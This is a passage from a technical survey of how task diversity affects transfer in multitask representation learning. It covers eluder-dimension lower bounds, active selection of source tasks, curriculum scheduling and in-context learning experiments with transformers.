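A second theorem uses the eluder dimension, a measure of complexity from the theory of sequential decision problems, to cover general classes of heads. In these problems, a learner repeatedly chooses an input and observes the value of an unknown function. The eluder dimension limits how many of these values the learner can fail to predict from earlier ones.

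An input x is δ-dependent on earlier inputs x_1, …, x_k if any two functions f and g in the class that satisfy

Σ_i (f(x_i) − g(x_i))² ≤ δ²

also differ by at most δ at x. Otherwise x is δ-independent of them, because its value could still be a surprise. The eluder dimension at scale δ is the length of the longest sequence in which every input is independent of all earlier ones, at some common scale of at least δ. For linear functions of r features with bounded weights, it is of order r log(1/δ), as *Towards Understanding the Benefit of Multitask Representation Learning in Decision Process* (2025) notes in comparing it to the dimension of a linear space.

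Inputs are usually used to test an unknown function. Task diversity reverses these roles, because the source heads are functions used to test an unknown representation. A new head depends on the source heads if any two feature vectors to which the source heads assign nearly the same values also get nearly the same value from the new head. Let d_E be the smallest number of heads on which every other head in the class depends.

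For example, suppose the representation is a severity score from 1 to 100, and each task is to predict whether the score is at least some threshold. Only the task with threshold 38 distinguishes a score of 37 from a score of 38. The source tasks therefore need to include all 99 thresholds from 2 to 100, and d_E is 99, even though the representation has only one feature. If they omit one threshold, such as 38, a representation that merges scores 37 and 38 will still fit every source task perfectly.

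Theorem 5 of Xu and Tewari states that for any T source tasks with T smaller than d_E, there are a target head, an input distribution and two representations for which

target error ≥ (T/2) × source error.

The proof that ν is at most 2/T uses a head that is independent of the source heads and two feature vectors, z and z′, that demonstrate this independence. The source heads' squared differences between z and z′ sum to at most δ², while the new head's squared difference is at least δ². The true representation sends half the inputs to each vector, and the wrong one sends all of them to z. The average source error is therefore at most δ²/(2T). The best constant prediction for the target is off by half the difference between the new head's values at z and z′, so its error is at least δ²/4.

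In the linear case, ν can stay near 1/r however many source tasks there are, but here ν may keep falling as tasks are added, until T reaches d_E. When ν = 2/T, a rate of (C_H + T·C_F)/(νN) becomes (C_H + T·C_F)/(2n), so adding tasks of the same size would not improve the guarantee for the worst target.

A large eluder dimension doesn't prove that many source tasks are necessary. The eluder dimension is the length of the longest sequence of surprises, while d_E is the size of the smallest sufficient set of heads, so d_E can be smaller. For single-ReLU heads, Theorem 4 proves directly that many source tasks are necessary. Its construction adapts one from *Provable Model-based Nonlinear Bandit and Reinforcement Learning* (2021), which studies how hard it is to find the best action when rewards are nonlinear. In *Understanding the Eluder Dimension*, Li, Foster and colleagues (2021) independently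 proved that ReLU functions can have an eluder dimension exponential in the number of features.

### Nonlinear heads that need few tasks

Li and colleagues also describe when this exponential growth cannot occur. If each function applies an increasing activation to a weighted sum of r features, and the activation's slope stays above some positive number, then r limits the eluder dimension much as it does for linear functions. An ordinary ReLU does not meet this condition because its slope is zero for negative inputs.

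The same condition restores the eigenvalue test for diversity. Suppose every head is σ(α·z), where the slope of σ always lies between s and 1. A difference between two weighted sums then shrinks by at most a factor of s when σ is applied, and never grows. Compared with linear heads that have the same weights, the source error is at least s² times as large and the target error no larger. If the class contains the best head on each representation, it follows that

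ν ≥ s² × (smallest eigenvalue of AᵀA/T).

A leaky ReLU has a small positive slope for negative inputs instead of zero. With a slope of 0.1, ν is at least a hundredth of the smallest eigenvalue, so r source tasks can again be enough. The guarantee weakens quickly as the slope approaches zero, and with a slope of 0.001 it ensures only that ν is at least a millionth of that eigenvalue.

Xu and Tewari describe another case in which nonlinear heads can need fewer tasks, where the heads are nearly linear in a longer list of functions of the features. Suppose each head is within ε of some weighted sum of the same q functions, φ(z). By Proposition 2, q source heads are then diverse with ν = 1/q if their weight vectors span all q dimensions. For example, if the heads are cubic functions of a severity score z, φ(z) consists of 1, z, z² and z³, and q is 4.

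Source heads that span the space do not always give this value of ν. The heads (0.995, ±0.1) span the plane, but their ν is 0.01. The proposition relies on the convex hull result, which covers only weighted averages of the source heads. For ν to be near 1/q for every target, the source heads must be well spread as well as linearly independent.

The list φ can also be very long. Xu and Tewari suggest using a Fourier series, which approximates a function by a sum of waves, and dropping the waves that contribute little. Keeping seven waves per feature and multiplying them across features gives 49 terms for two features and 7¹⁰, or about 282 million, for ten. So this approach works best with few features, or with heads known to need only a few terms.

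### One task with many outputs

Du and colleagues note that a single dataset with many classes, such as ImageNet, can supply diverse heads. Xu and Tewari show more generally that one task with p outputs can count as p tasks. With squared loss, this follows almost immediately, because each output has its own head on the shared representation and the loss is the sum of p separate losses, so the representation has to fit all p heads at once. If the p heads are diverse as separate tasks, the combined task is equally diverse. Its ν is p times larger, but only because its loss is a sum instead of an average.

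Classification with many classes is more complicated, because the heads produce scores that are converted into probabilities. Xu and Tewari assume that all scores lie between −log b and log b and that every class has a true probability of at least 1/b_*. They conclude that ν is smaller than with squared loss by a factor of at most 2b_*²b⁴. With 1,000 classes, the least likely class has a probability of at most 0.001, so b_* is at least 1,000 and the upper limit on the factor is at least two million. The result is a reason to expect transfer from ImageNet, but this limit is too large to give a usable estimate of how much data transfer takes.

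Their theorem also needs a qualification. Adding the same number to every class's score leaves the probabilities unchanged, so only differences between the heads matter. Suppose a task has two classes with heads (1, 1) and (1, −1) on inflammation and kidney function. The heads span both features, but inflammation adds equally to both scores and cancels out, so a representation without inflammation would predict the probabilities perfectly. The differences between the heads must therefore span the features, and a task with p classes covers at most p − 1 directions. With 1,000 classes, losing one direction matters little unless a target depends on it.

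### What the simulations found

Xu and Tewari tested these predictions on small neural networks. By default, the input and each hidden layer had four units, and the first five layers formed the representation. The source task was a single regression with four outputs and 1,000 samples, and the target task had one output and 100 samples. They trained in the usual two stages and compared the results with a network trained on the target samples alone. They averaged every result over 100 runs.

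The first two experiments varied the number of samples and the number of shared layers. Target error fell with more source and target samples, although 10,000 source samples were not significantly better than 1,000. The baseline did worst with few target samples, but nearly caught up at 1,000. With total depth fixed at six layers, sharing any number of layers from one to five helped, and sharing five helped most.

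The third experiment varied the number of source outputs from one to eight while keeping the product of samples and outputs at 4,000. Both the average target error and its variation between runs fell as outputs were added. This agrees with the theory, but more outputs also meant fewer distinct inputs, so the experiment did not vary diversity alone. With only four features, linear heads cannot cover new directions after the fourth output.

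The fourth experiment used nonlinear source heads with one, two or three layers and an activation function just before the output. Pretraining gave no significant benefit over the baseline at any depth, and Xu and Tewari report a negative effect with two and three layers. The result is consistent with their lower bound but does not establish that a shortage of source tasks was the cause, because they did not test whether more nonlinear source tasks would restore the benefit. A final ReLU also discards information by turning negative values into zero, and deeper heads may be harder to train.

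### How the choice of representations changes the count

Theorems 4 and 5 allow the true and wrong representations to be almost any two functions. A smaller class H can rule out the wrong one. For example, r tasks with nonlinear heads can be enough for the estimator of Niu and colleagues when the representation is linear and the inputs are Gaussian. A linear map cannot send all inputs to one uncovered point while leaving the answers to every source task unchanged.

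*Bridging Lifelong and Multi-Task Representation Learning via Algorithm and Complexity Measure* defines a later measure, the task-eluder dimension, that depends on the choice of H. Under this measure, a task is informative only if some other representation in H fits all earlier tasks but not this one. Zhang and colleagues point out another weakness in the general upper bounds for nonlinear heads from Tripuraneni and colleagues and from Watkins and colleagues. These bounds depend on the spread of the inputs instead of the noise level, so they stay large even when the data contain almost no noise.

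Restricting the targets can also reduce the number of source tasks needed. In the published version of their paper, Xu and Tewari suggest that the targets of interest may form only a small part of the class of heads. The exponential count comes from requiring the source tasks to cover every possible cap. For a single known target, the source tasks only need to distinguish feature vectors that the target's head maps to different outputs.

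## Choosing source tasks for a given target

The bounds so far take the source data as given, but a learner can often decide how many samples to draw from each source task. Zhang and colleagues leave low diversity and unbalanced source data out of their theory, but note that these problems motivate work on active learning, in which the learner chooses its own data. The best number of samples to draw from each task depends on whether the learner already knows the target.

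### Covering all directions or only those the target uses

Suppose a share p_j of the source samples comes from task j. The weighted version of AᵀA/T is then

M = Σ_j p_jα_jα_jᵀ.

If the target is unknown, its head may point in any direction, so the learner should choose each source task's share of the samples to make the smallest eigenvalue of M as large as possible. If the target head α_0 is known, the learner should reduce α_0ᵀM⁺α_0, which is μ_F with each task weighted by its share of the samples. *Active Representation Learning for General Task Space with Applications in Robotics* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2023) calls these two aims target-agnostic and target-aware.

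For a known target, the useful quantity is the relevance vector w, which lists the weights with which the source heads combine to give the target head:

Σ_j w_jα_j = α_0, or Aᵀw = α_0.

The absolute value of w_j measures how much the target relies on source task j. With more than r source tasks, there are usually many solutions. *Active Multi-Task Representation Learning* (Chen, Du and Jamieson, 2022) uses the one that minimizes Σw_j².

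The relevance vector shows where samples are worth most. Let e_j be the error on source task j that comes from the learned subspace, and n_j the number of samples from that task. With isotropic inputs and noise of variance 1, fitting the pooled data keeps Σ_j n_je_j to about dr + Tr. The part of the target that the subspace misses is the sum of the parts missed on the source tasks, weighted by w. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

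target error ≤ (dr + Tr) × Σ_j w_j²/n_j,

up to constants. The proof also requires more than d samples from every source task, however irrelevant.

If N samples are split evenly across the T source tasks, the last sum equals TΣw_j²/N. For a fixed w, the sum is smallest when n_j is proportional to |w_j|, where it equals (Σ|w_j|)²/N. This minimum can be T times smaller than the uniform value if a single source task accounts for the whole target.

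### A case with three sources

In the hospital example with r = 2, suppose the source heads are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0.5). The target is again the response to a drug that the kidneys clear, with head (0, 1). The inflammation task is irrelevant to this target. The shortest relevance vector is (0, 0.8, 0.4), which reproduces the target head because 0.8 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 1.

The table compares four ways of dividing the samples. Each factor multiplies the number of source samples needed for a given accuracy. The factor is α_0ᵀM⁺α_0 for the drug target and the reciprocal of the smallest eigenvalue of M for the worst target of length 1.

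| Shares of the three tasks | Factor for the drug target | Factor for the worst target |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 2.4 | 3 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 0, 0.8, 0.2 | 1.18 | no guarantee |
| 0, 1, 0 | 1 | no guarantee |

The shares 0.5, 0.5 and 0 are best for an unknown target. The third row samples in proportion to the squared entries of the shortest relevance vector, as Chen, Du and Jamieson do. With d = 1,000, reducing the error from the learned subspace to 0.01 takes about 480,000 source samples with equal shares and 200,000 if all come from the second task.

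The difference is much larger for the earlier set of 99 inflammation tasks and one kidney task. Uniform sampling has a factor of 100 for the drug target, compared with 1 for sampling only the kidney task. However, a representation learned only from the kidney task may be useless for a target that depends on inflammation.

### Estimating relevance while sampling

In practice the learner knows neither the heads nor w. The algorithm of Chen, Du and Jamieson estimates them in rounds. It starts by treating all source tasks as equally relevant, with ŵ_j = 1/T, and sets a precision level ε, which it halves after every round. Each round has three steps:

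1. Draw the larger of Kŵ_j²/ε² and K/ε samples from source task j, where K is a constant fixed in advance.
2. Fit the representation and the source heads to these samples, then fit the target head on the learned features.
3. Replace ŵ with the shortest vector that combines the fitted source heads into the fitted target head.

Without the minimum of K/ε samples, the algorithm would never again sample a relevant task whose weight it had estimated as zero in an early round. When ε halves, this minimum doubles, while the number of samples from a task with a fixed positive weight quadruples, so exploration takes up a shrinking share of the budget.

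Rough estimates of the task weights are enough. The proof shows that if a task's true weight is well above √ε, its estimate is between 1/16 and 4 times that weight. For the other tasks, the estimate is at most 4√ε.

To reach an excess risk of η on the target, Theorem 4.1 requires a total number of source samples of order

r(d + T)·s·Σw_j²/η + Tdr²R√s/(a³√η).

Here s is roughly the number of source tasks with relevance above √η, R bounds the lengths of the heads, and a is a lower bound on √(Tν), the smallest singular value of A. The first term is the number of samples needed when the relevance vector is known. Uniform sampling has the same term with T in place of s. The second term is the number of samples needed for exploration, and it grows more slowly as η shrinks.

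The exploration term can be larger than the first term, although Chen, Du and Jamieson expect it to matter little for reasonable values of d, r and T. With 99 inflammation tasks, one kidney task and d = 1,000, the value of a is 1. For an excess risk η of 0.01, the first term is 220,000 and the exploration term is 4 million. The exploration term stays larger until η falls below about 0.00003. The total is still well below the 22 million samples that the uniform bound requires.

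### What the experiments found

Chen, Du and Jamieson tested the method on MNIST-C, a set of handwritten digits with 16 kinds of image corruption, such as blur or changed brightness. Each combination of a corruption and a digit gave one task, such as telling blurred 2s from other blurred digits, for a total of 160 tasks. Each task served as the target once. The algorithm ran for four rounds and used 30,000 to 40,000 source samples in total. A uniform sampler got the same amount of data.

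With a linear representation of 50 features and 500 target samples, the algorithm's average accuracy was 1.1 percentage points higher than with uniform sampling, and it did at least as well on 136 of the 160 targets. With a small convolutional network and 200 target samples, its average accuracy was 0.68 points higher, and it did at least as well on 133 targets. These gains look small partly because always answering "no" is right about 90% of the time.

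The estimated relevance also made sense for the blurred 2s, where the linear model drew most of its samples from tasks about 2s with other corruptions. The convolutional network spread its samples more widely. Chen, Du and Jamieson suggest it may have found less obvious relationships between tasks, or its relevance estimates may have been poor, since the theory covers only linear representations.

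### Relevance depends on a representation not yet learned

The purpose of w is to choose the data for learning the representation, but computing w requires the source and target heads, and fitting those heads requires the representation.

This circularity can make the relevance estimates unreliable. Suppose the first round yields a representation that captures inflammation but not kidney function. The fitted heads for the kidney task and the drug target are then mostly noise, and so is the relevance computed from them. The drug target's own samples would reveal a poor fit, but they would not show which source task could improve it.

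The minimum sample size resolves the circularity only if it is large enough to detect the weakest direction that might matter for the target. Setting it requires knowing the lower bound a in advance. The constant K is proportional to 1/a⁶, so halving a multiplies the minimum by 64. For the 99 inflammation tasks and one kidney task, the formula gives a K of about 26 million samples per task, even without its logarithmic factors. Chen, Du and Jamieson rescaled the constants in their experiments.

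Nobody can reliably measure *a* without the representation either, for the same reasons that the smallest eigenvalue is hard to measure. The algorithm therefore doesn't require the relevance vector to be known, and instead makes a weaker assumption about the source tasks as a whole. If no source task uses kidney function, that assumption is false and the drug target has no true relevance vector. The third step can still return a vector, because noise usually gives the fitted source heads full rank.

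### Fewer sources with the lasso

*Improved Active Multi-Task Representation Learning via Lasso* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) chooses the relevance vector that minimizes Σ|w_j| instead of Σw_j² and samples in proportion to |w_j|. In the case with three sources, this vector is (0, 1, 0), which gives the last row of the table. The paper proves that this choice minimizes the bound on the target error as N grows. A solution with at most r nonzero weights always exists, so the learner needs to sample from at most r sources after exploration.

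Using few sources helps when each one takes a lot of work to set up. In robotics, for example, preparing a test environment may take weeks, after which collecting data is easy. If every source takes a fixed amount of effort to set up, the ideal solution has the fewest nonzero weights. Finding that solution is computationally intractable in general, and Wang and colleagues approximate it by minimizing Σ|w_j|.

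Their algorithm has one round of exploration and one of targeted sampling. It estimates w by lasso regression of the fitted target head on the fitted source heads. The number of exploration samples doesn't depend on η, whereas it grows like 1/√η in the earlier method. But the constants are far larger, and for the 99 inflammation tasks and one kidney task, the exploration round as printed requires nearly 8 × 10¹⁶ samples. The method still needs a lower bound on the smallest singular value.

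Wang and colleagues claim that their strategy is strictly better in the worst case, by a factor of about T/r² when T is well above r². Their theorem cannot be correct as printed. Suppose r = 1 and all source and target heads equal 1. All N samples then carry information about the same d weights, so no method can have a worst-case error below about d/N, but the theorem gives about d/(TN). Its upper bound would hold if the singular value were computed from only the selected sources' heads. The problem does not affect the comparison for a particular w, where the new strategy's bound is never worse than those of the other two strategies.

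On MNIST-C with a linear representation, the earlier algorithm had an average accuracy of 92.6%. The lasso method's average was 0.54 percentage points higher, and it did at least as well on 126 of 160 targets. Wang and colleagues also tested a convolutional network, allowing only ten sources after exploration. Choosing the sources at random gave 94.3% accuracy, and choosing them with the lasso gave 2.2 points more.

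### Designing new source tasks

Both methods choose from a fixed list of tasks. Chen, Huang and colleagues instead let the learner create tasks by adjusting continuous settings, such as the wind speed in a drone test. A vector of known settings describes each task, and the task's head is an unknown linear function of that vector. Their method also covers a distribution of targets rather than a single one.

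Mixing settings changes which relevance vector is best. Suppose two settings each produce the head (0, 1) at full strength, and the learner may choose any vector of settings with length at most 1. Setting both to 0.71 gives the head (0, 1.41), which doubles the variance of the signal and halves the number of samples needed. A fixed list of the two original tasks does not include this one. The number of samples therefore depends on the smallest Σw_j² with continuous settings and on the smallest (Σ|w_j|)² with a fixed list.

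The algorithm first explores all the settings coarsely. It then repeatedly samples about r tasks that together cover the whole feature space, and adds tasks that match the directions the targets use. For a single target, the leading term in the number of source samples is

rd·Σw_j²/η,

where w is the shortest vector of settings that produces the target head. The theory assumes Gaussian inputs, a linear representation and settings that can take any value in a ball. With several targets, it also requires some labelled target data from known settings. Whether this last requirement is necessary is an open question.

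On synthetic data, target-aware selection matched the final test loss of uniform sampling with 32% to 39% of the source samples, depending on the type of representation. Selection without a known target needed 45% to 68%. In a simulated pendulum with varying wind, gravity and damping, target-aware selection reduced the loss by up to 20%, while uniform sampling led to negative transfer on the target shown. On data from real drone flights, the algorithm correctly identified other flights by the same type of drone as the most relevant sources.

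### Scheduling for diversity without a target

*On the Statistical Benefits of Curriculum Learning* (Xu and Tewari, 2021) studies how to cover every direction when the source heads are unknown. Sampling all the tasks equally can cover some directions poorly. With the 99 inflammation tasks and one kidney task, it gives M a smallest eigenvalue of 0.01. Splitting the samples equally between the kidney task and any one inflammation task would raise that to 0.5.

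The scheduler finds this balance through optimism, a standard principle in sequential decision problems. For each task, it maintains a confidence set of weight vectors compatible with the data so far. At each step, it samples from the task that would raise the smallest eigenvalue most if each task's true weight vector were the most favourable one in its set. If the chosen task adds nothing new, the extra data shrink its confidence set and the scheduler moves on to another task.

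Suppose that for every direction of length 1, at least one source task has a squared overlap of λ or more with it. Up to constants and logarithms, Theorem 4 guarantees that the smallest eigenvalue of M is at least

λ/r − √(drT/(λN)).

In the hospital case λ is 0.5, since a direction halfway between the two features has a squared overlap of 0.5 with every task. With d = 1,000 and 40 million samples, the guarantee is 0.15, or 15 times the value for equal sampling. The guarantee is vacuous below about 6 million samples. Theorem 5 shows that every scheduler loses some diversity on some set of tasks, by an amount that shrinks only as 1/√N. The gap between the two theorems is equivalent to a factor of dr⁴ in the number of samples.

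The scheduler can choose where to sample without a lower bound on the smallest singular value. However, it starts with more than d samples from every task and refits the whole model after each new sample, which would take a lot of computation for a large network.

### When the data cannot show which tasks are relevant

Xu and Tewari also examine linear regression tasks that share no representation. One source task has exactly the same weight vector as the target, but the learner does not know which one. Without target data, no algorithm can identify it. Even if the learner can sample the target, an error of order log(T)/N times the target's noise variance is unavoidable when the other sources are very different. This is much smaller than the d/N for learning the target alone, by a factor of about 200 when d = 1,000 and T = 100, although estimating the weights from the source data adds further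 error.

In this setting, Xu and Tewari also justify a popular rule that selects the task that would most reduce the target loss at the next step. The rule nearly matches the best fixed choice of tasks if the learner knows these reductions exactly. It does not require a relevance vector, but they say it is unclear how to apply it to shared representations.

*When More Data Doesn't Help* (preprint, January 2026) proves a stronger negative result for another setting. Its tasks are binary classification problems that all have the same best classifier but differ in how much their data reveal about it. The learner receives fixed datasets and cannot choose what to sample. The question is whether this learner can do as well as one that knows which datasets are most informative.

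In one example in *When More Data Doesn't Help*, only one dataset is informative. Its labels are correct slightly more than half the time, while the labels in all the others are coin tosses. Suppose there are 100 million datasets of 10,000 samples each, and labels in the informative one are correct 51.5% of the time. A learner that is told which dataset is informative picks the wrong classifier at most 10% of the time. Without this information or any target data, every learner picks the wrong one at least 14% of the time in the worst case, because many of the other datasets look just as informative by chance.

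The main theorem extends this idea to a standard restriction on label noise and shows that the disadvantage persists however many samples each task has, provided the number of tasks grows fast enough. At an intermediate noise level, the construction uses at least 10 billion tasks with 10 samples each, or about 10²⁶ tasks with 20 samples each. When the number of tasks grows only as a power of log n, pooling all the data is nearly optimal.

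The theorem is consistent with the guarantees for active selection. The algorithms of Chen, Du and Jamieson and of Wang and colleagues use labelled target data, can request more samples from any source and assume a known lower bound on the smallest singular value. The impossibility result applies to a learner without outside information about the sources, such as that bound.

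## Task diversity in trained neural networks

Xu and Tewari's simulations tested the two-stage method on very small networks. Later experiments used larger networks, often with no clear division between representation and heads. Their results are mixed, partly because researchers use "diversity" for three different quantities: the number of distinct tasks, the distance between tasks in some embedding (a list of numbers that describes each task), and how fully the heads span the feature space.

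The table shows all three for heads on inflammation and kidney function. Cosine distance is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors, averaged here over all pairs of tasks.

| Source heads | Number of tasks | Average cosine distance | ν |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half (1, 0), half (−1, 0) | 1,000 | 1 | 0 |
| Half (0.995, 0.1), half (0.995, −0.1) | 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| One (1, 0), one (0, 1) | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |

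For linear heads, the transfer theorems depend on the span of the heads, through ν. The number of tasks matters mainly because it limits the span, although it also sets the error in the older bounds for randomly drawn tasks. The theorems don't use the average distance between heads, which can be large even when the span is small. For example, opposite heads are far apart, but they lie on one line and never involve kidney function.

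### Two ways to solve a task from a prompt

In-context learning is a trained network's ability to perform a new task from examples in its input, called the prompt, without changing its weights. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) studied it with linear regression in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*. Each prompt contained up to 16 pairs (x, y) from one task, y = β·x + noise, where β was the task's weight vector, x had eight dimensions and the noise had variance 0.25. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, was trained to predict each y from its x and the pairs before it. The training prompts used a fixed list of T weight vectors drawn from a Gaussian distribution, and the test prompts used new vectors from the same distribution.

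Two known predictors show what the network might learn. The first assumes that the task is on the training list. It averages the listed vectors, giving vector β_t a weight proportional to

exp(−Σ_i (y_i − β_t·x_i)²/(2σ²)),

where σ² is the noise variance and the sum runs over the pairs seen so far. No predictor has a lower expected training loss. The second is ridge regression on the pairs in the prompt, which is optimal for new Gaussian tasks and ignores the list.

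Suppose x is a single number, the training slopes are −1 and 1, and a prompt comes from a task with slope 0.3. As examples accumulate, the first predictor's slope approaches 1, the training slope closer to 0.3, while ridge regression's slope approaches 0.3 itself.

### Where the switch occurred

With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer's error matched that of the list-based predictor, so it did well on training tasks and badly on new ones. With more tasks, its behaviour moved towards ridge regression. To test whether this change was gradual or had a real threshold, Raventós and colleagues increased the number of prompts per task while keeping the list of tasks fixed. With about 1,000 to 16,000 tasks, more prompts moved the transformer away from ridge regression. Above a threshold between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵ tasks, more prompts moved it closer, even though this raised the training loss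 above the achievable minimum.

The threshold depended on the network as well as the tasks. For a smaller transformer, it fell between 2¹¹ and 2¹² tasks. Stronger weight decay, a penalty on large weights, lowered the threshold but also made predictions worse. When the input dimension rose from 8 to 16 and 32, with a larger network, the threshold rose from roughly 2¹⁴ to 2¹⁵ and 2¹⁶. This growth is modest compared with the number of tasks needed to cover the space of weight vectors densely, which grows exponentially with dimension.

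The eigenvalue condition does not predict this threshold. Eight random vectors already span eight dimensions. The random-matrix formula used earlier puts ν at about 42% of its maximum with 64 tasks and 96% with 2¹⁴, so ν was already close to its maximum when the switch occurred.

The likely reason is that the theorems assume a learner already programmed to fit a new head by least squares in the second stage, whereas a transformer has to learn a fitting procedure during training. The training loss favours a procedure that works only for the listed tasks. The inputs here are also the features, so the network has no hidden subspace to find. The experiment therefore tests whether a network learns a general way of fitting heads, not whether its representation contains the right features.

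### Tasks from part of the space

The new tasks in that experiment came from the same distribution as the training tasks. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) instead trained networks on one region of task space and tested them on the rest. Each task was defined by a ten-dimensional weight vector of length 1. The training vectors lay within an angle φ of a fixed direction, forming a cap on a sphere that covers the whole sphere when φ = 180°. The researchers drew a new vector for every prompt, so training was not limited to a fixed set of tasks.

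Without noise, transformers trained on caps narrower than about 120° did well inside the cap and worse outside it. At about 120° and above, they did about equally well everywhere, including on vectors nearly opposite the centre of the cap. Noise of variance 0.25 moved the transition to about 135°. Changing the number of dimensions or layers did not move it noticeably.

This result is less dramatic than it sounds, because a 120° cap covers about 94% of the sphere in ten dimensions. But in three dimensions the cap covers only 75%, and the transition was still near 120°. For a task outside the cap, a predictor limited to tasks inside it would settle on the nearest vector in the cap, so the networks had learned something more general.

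The smallest eigenvalue doesn't predict this transition either. Even a 15° cap spans all ten dimensions, with ν of about 0.006. At 90°, ν reaches its maximum of 0.1, because β and −β contribute equally to AᵀA/T and a hemisphere contains one of each pair. At 120°, ν is about 0.083. The networks thus began to generalize fully only after the cap had widened past the angle that maximizes ν.

Goddard and colleagues also trained 480 models, varying the cap's angle and the number of tasks, from 4 to 2,048. Models trained on too few tasks failed even on new tasks from inside the cap. Models trained on enough tasks from a narrow cap succeeded on new tasks inside it but failed on those outside. Only models trained on many tasks from a wide cap succeeded everywhere, so neither the number of tasks nor their spread could fully replace the other.

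### When the span does decide

The span does decide the outcome for a simpler network. Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning*, analysed a single layer of linear attention, a simplified version of the transformer's main component. Its prediction has the form

ŷ = xᵀMc, with c = (1/n) Σ_i y_ix_i,

where n is here the number of pairs in the prompt and M is a matrix learned in training. With isotropic inputs and many pairs, c is close to β, so the prediction is accurate whenever M leaves β unchanged.

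They draw the training vectors from Gaussian distributions concentrated on several subspaces, and prove that the trained model generalizes to every task in the combined span of these subspaces, including regions where the training distribution has no density. Outside the span, the error grows with the angle to it. In the idealized case of a long prompt without noise, the error for a vector of length 1 at an angle θ is sin²θ, the same as in the earlier example of a misaligned representation.

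A predictor of this form depends on the training tasks only through the average of ββᵀ, which is AᵀA/T with the weight vectors as heads. It would therefore learn the same M from a hemisphere as from the whole sphere. The transformers of Goddard and colleagues did not generalize fully from a hemisphere, presumably because they are flexible enough to also learn the shape of the task distribution. Linear attention cannot memorize the training tasks because it cannot represent the list-based predictor, and this is partly why the span of the tasks is enough.

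Kwon and colleagues use "diversity" in a different sense, to mean a mixture of two or more subspaces that partly overlap. Compared with a single distribution over the same combined span, the mixture shortened the early period in which the loss hardly falls, both in theory and in experiments with a GPT-2 transformer. In their model, training first finds the directions that the subspaces share and then quickly learns the rest. Diversity in this sense affects the speed of learning, while the span determines which new tasks the model can solve.

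No kind of diversity within a class of functions guarantees success outside it. In *Can In-context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-distribution Tasks?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that a GPT-2 model given unfamiliar functions behaved as if it were fitting the examples with a function from its training class. This corresponds to a failure of realizability in the theorems.

### Whether memorization is only delayed

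In *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, Turnbull and Simon (2026) question whether the number of tasks is what matters in the setting of Raventós and colleagues. They replace the transformer with kernel regression, which fits a weighted sum of fixed features. As the number of training prompts grows, kernel regression learns polynomials of increasing degree in the prompt. It first predicts with the average training task, and at degree three it comes close to ridge regression. Higher-degree terms then pull its predictions towards the nearest training task.

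In an example with 16 tasks in five dimensions, the error on new tasks fell and then rose as training data increased. The theory matched experiments with up to 50,000 prompts, and the rest of the curve, up to 10¹² prompts, is a prediction. According to the theory, the general solution is an incomplete form of the memorizing solution.

The general solution uses only the mean and covariance of the training tasks, which together determine AᵀA/T. Memorization also uses finer statistics, such as how the tasks cluster. Turnbull and Simon report that removing these statistics substantially delayed memorization in transformers, even when the number of tasks was held fixed. They conclude that generalization depends on how closely the training tasks resemble a Gaussian sample, not on how many there are. In practice the two are related, because a larger set of random Gaussian vectors resembles a Gaussian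 distribution more closely.

If transformers behave like kernel regression, they would memorize any finite number of tasks given enough training. Raventós and colleagues found no sign of this above the threshold when they trained the smaller transformer for two million steps, four times as long as usual. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) hypothesizes that a network never starts to memorize above a critical number of tasks, and supports this with measurements in which the time to memorization appears to diverge. No finite training run can show whether memorization would never happen or would just happen much later.

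Other recent models reproduce the basic pattern. In *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026), the error on new tasks rises during training when there are few tasks and falls steadily when there are many. *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (2026) compares a kernel method with one that learns features, using 24 to 192 tasks and a fixed total of 1.2 million prompts. More tasks narrowed the performance gap between new and familiar tasks for both methods, but the kernel method became less accurate on familiar tasks.

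### Fine-tuning in small mathematical worlds

In *Studying the Effects of Task Diversity Using Small Mathematical Worlds*, Meng, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested transfer with a setup closer to the two-stage method. They trained small transformers on 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 tasks about integers, such as addition or finding the greatest common divisor, then fine-tuned all the weights on a few examples of a new task. In a second set of experiments, the tasks were about properties of permutations, which are reorderings of a list.

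Linear heads, called probes, were fitted to each frozen network to test its representation on tasks it had not been trained on. For integers, the share of variance that the probes explained rose from 0.20 with one training task to 0.37 with 16. For permutations it rose from 0.21 to 0.31 with eight tasks and then levelled off, but an untrained network already reached 0.215. A simpler architecture showed no such trend on integers.

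Fine-tuning depended much more on which tasks the training set included. The clearest case was the predecessor task (returning n − 1) with 20 fine-tuning examples.

| Training tasks | Accuracy on predecessor |
|---|---|
| None (random weights) | 0% |
| 4 | 0.3% |
| 8, including successor (n + 1) | 72.2% |
| The same 8 without successor | 16.6% |
| 16, including successor and subtraction | 21.0% |
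| The same 16, trained twice as long | 36.1% |

In terms of the relevance vector, a natural interpretation is that the target relies on successor more than on any other source task. But removing successor also gave each of the other seven tasks more training, so the comparison does not fully isolate the effect of removing it. The set of 16 did worse than the set of eight even though it contained subtraction, of which predecessor is a special case. Every network trained for the same number of steps, so those trained on 16 tasks saw half as many examples of each. Training them twice as long restored the number of examples per task but made up only part of the difference. Accuracy on addition, a training task, also fell from 86% with eight tasks to 35% with 16, so the larger set may have been too much for these networks to learn.

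The results also varied widely across runs, tasks and learning rates. Each average comes from three runs, and the standard deviation for the 72.2% figure is 10.5 points. With eight training tasks, accuracy after 20 examples was below 1% for the least common multiple and zero for sorting. For permutations, the advantage of 16 training tasks over random weights was 11.7 points at one learning rate and 3.0 at another.

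### Few-shot image classification

Earlier evidence from images seemed to contradict the idea that diversity helps. *The Effect of Diversity in Meta-Learning* (Kumar, Deleu and Bengio, 2022) compared eight ways of sampling training tasks, using six learning algorithms and four image datasets. A typical task was to tell five classes apart after seeing one image of each. The paper measured diversity by the volume that the sampled tasks span in a trained network's embedding space, scaled so that uniform sampling scores 1. The samplers scored from 0 to 12.86.

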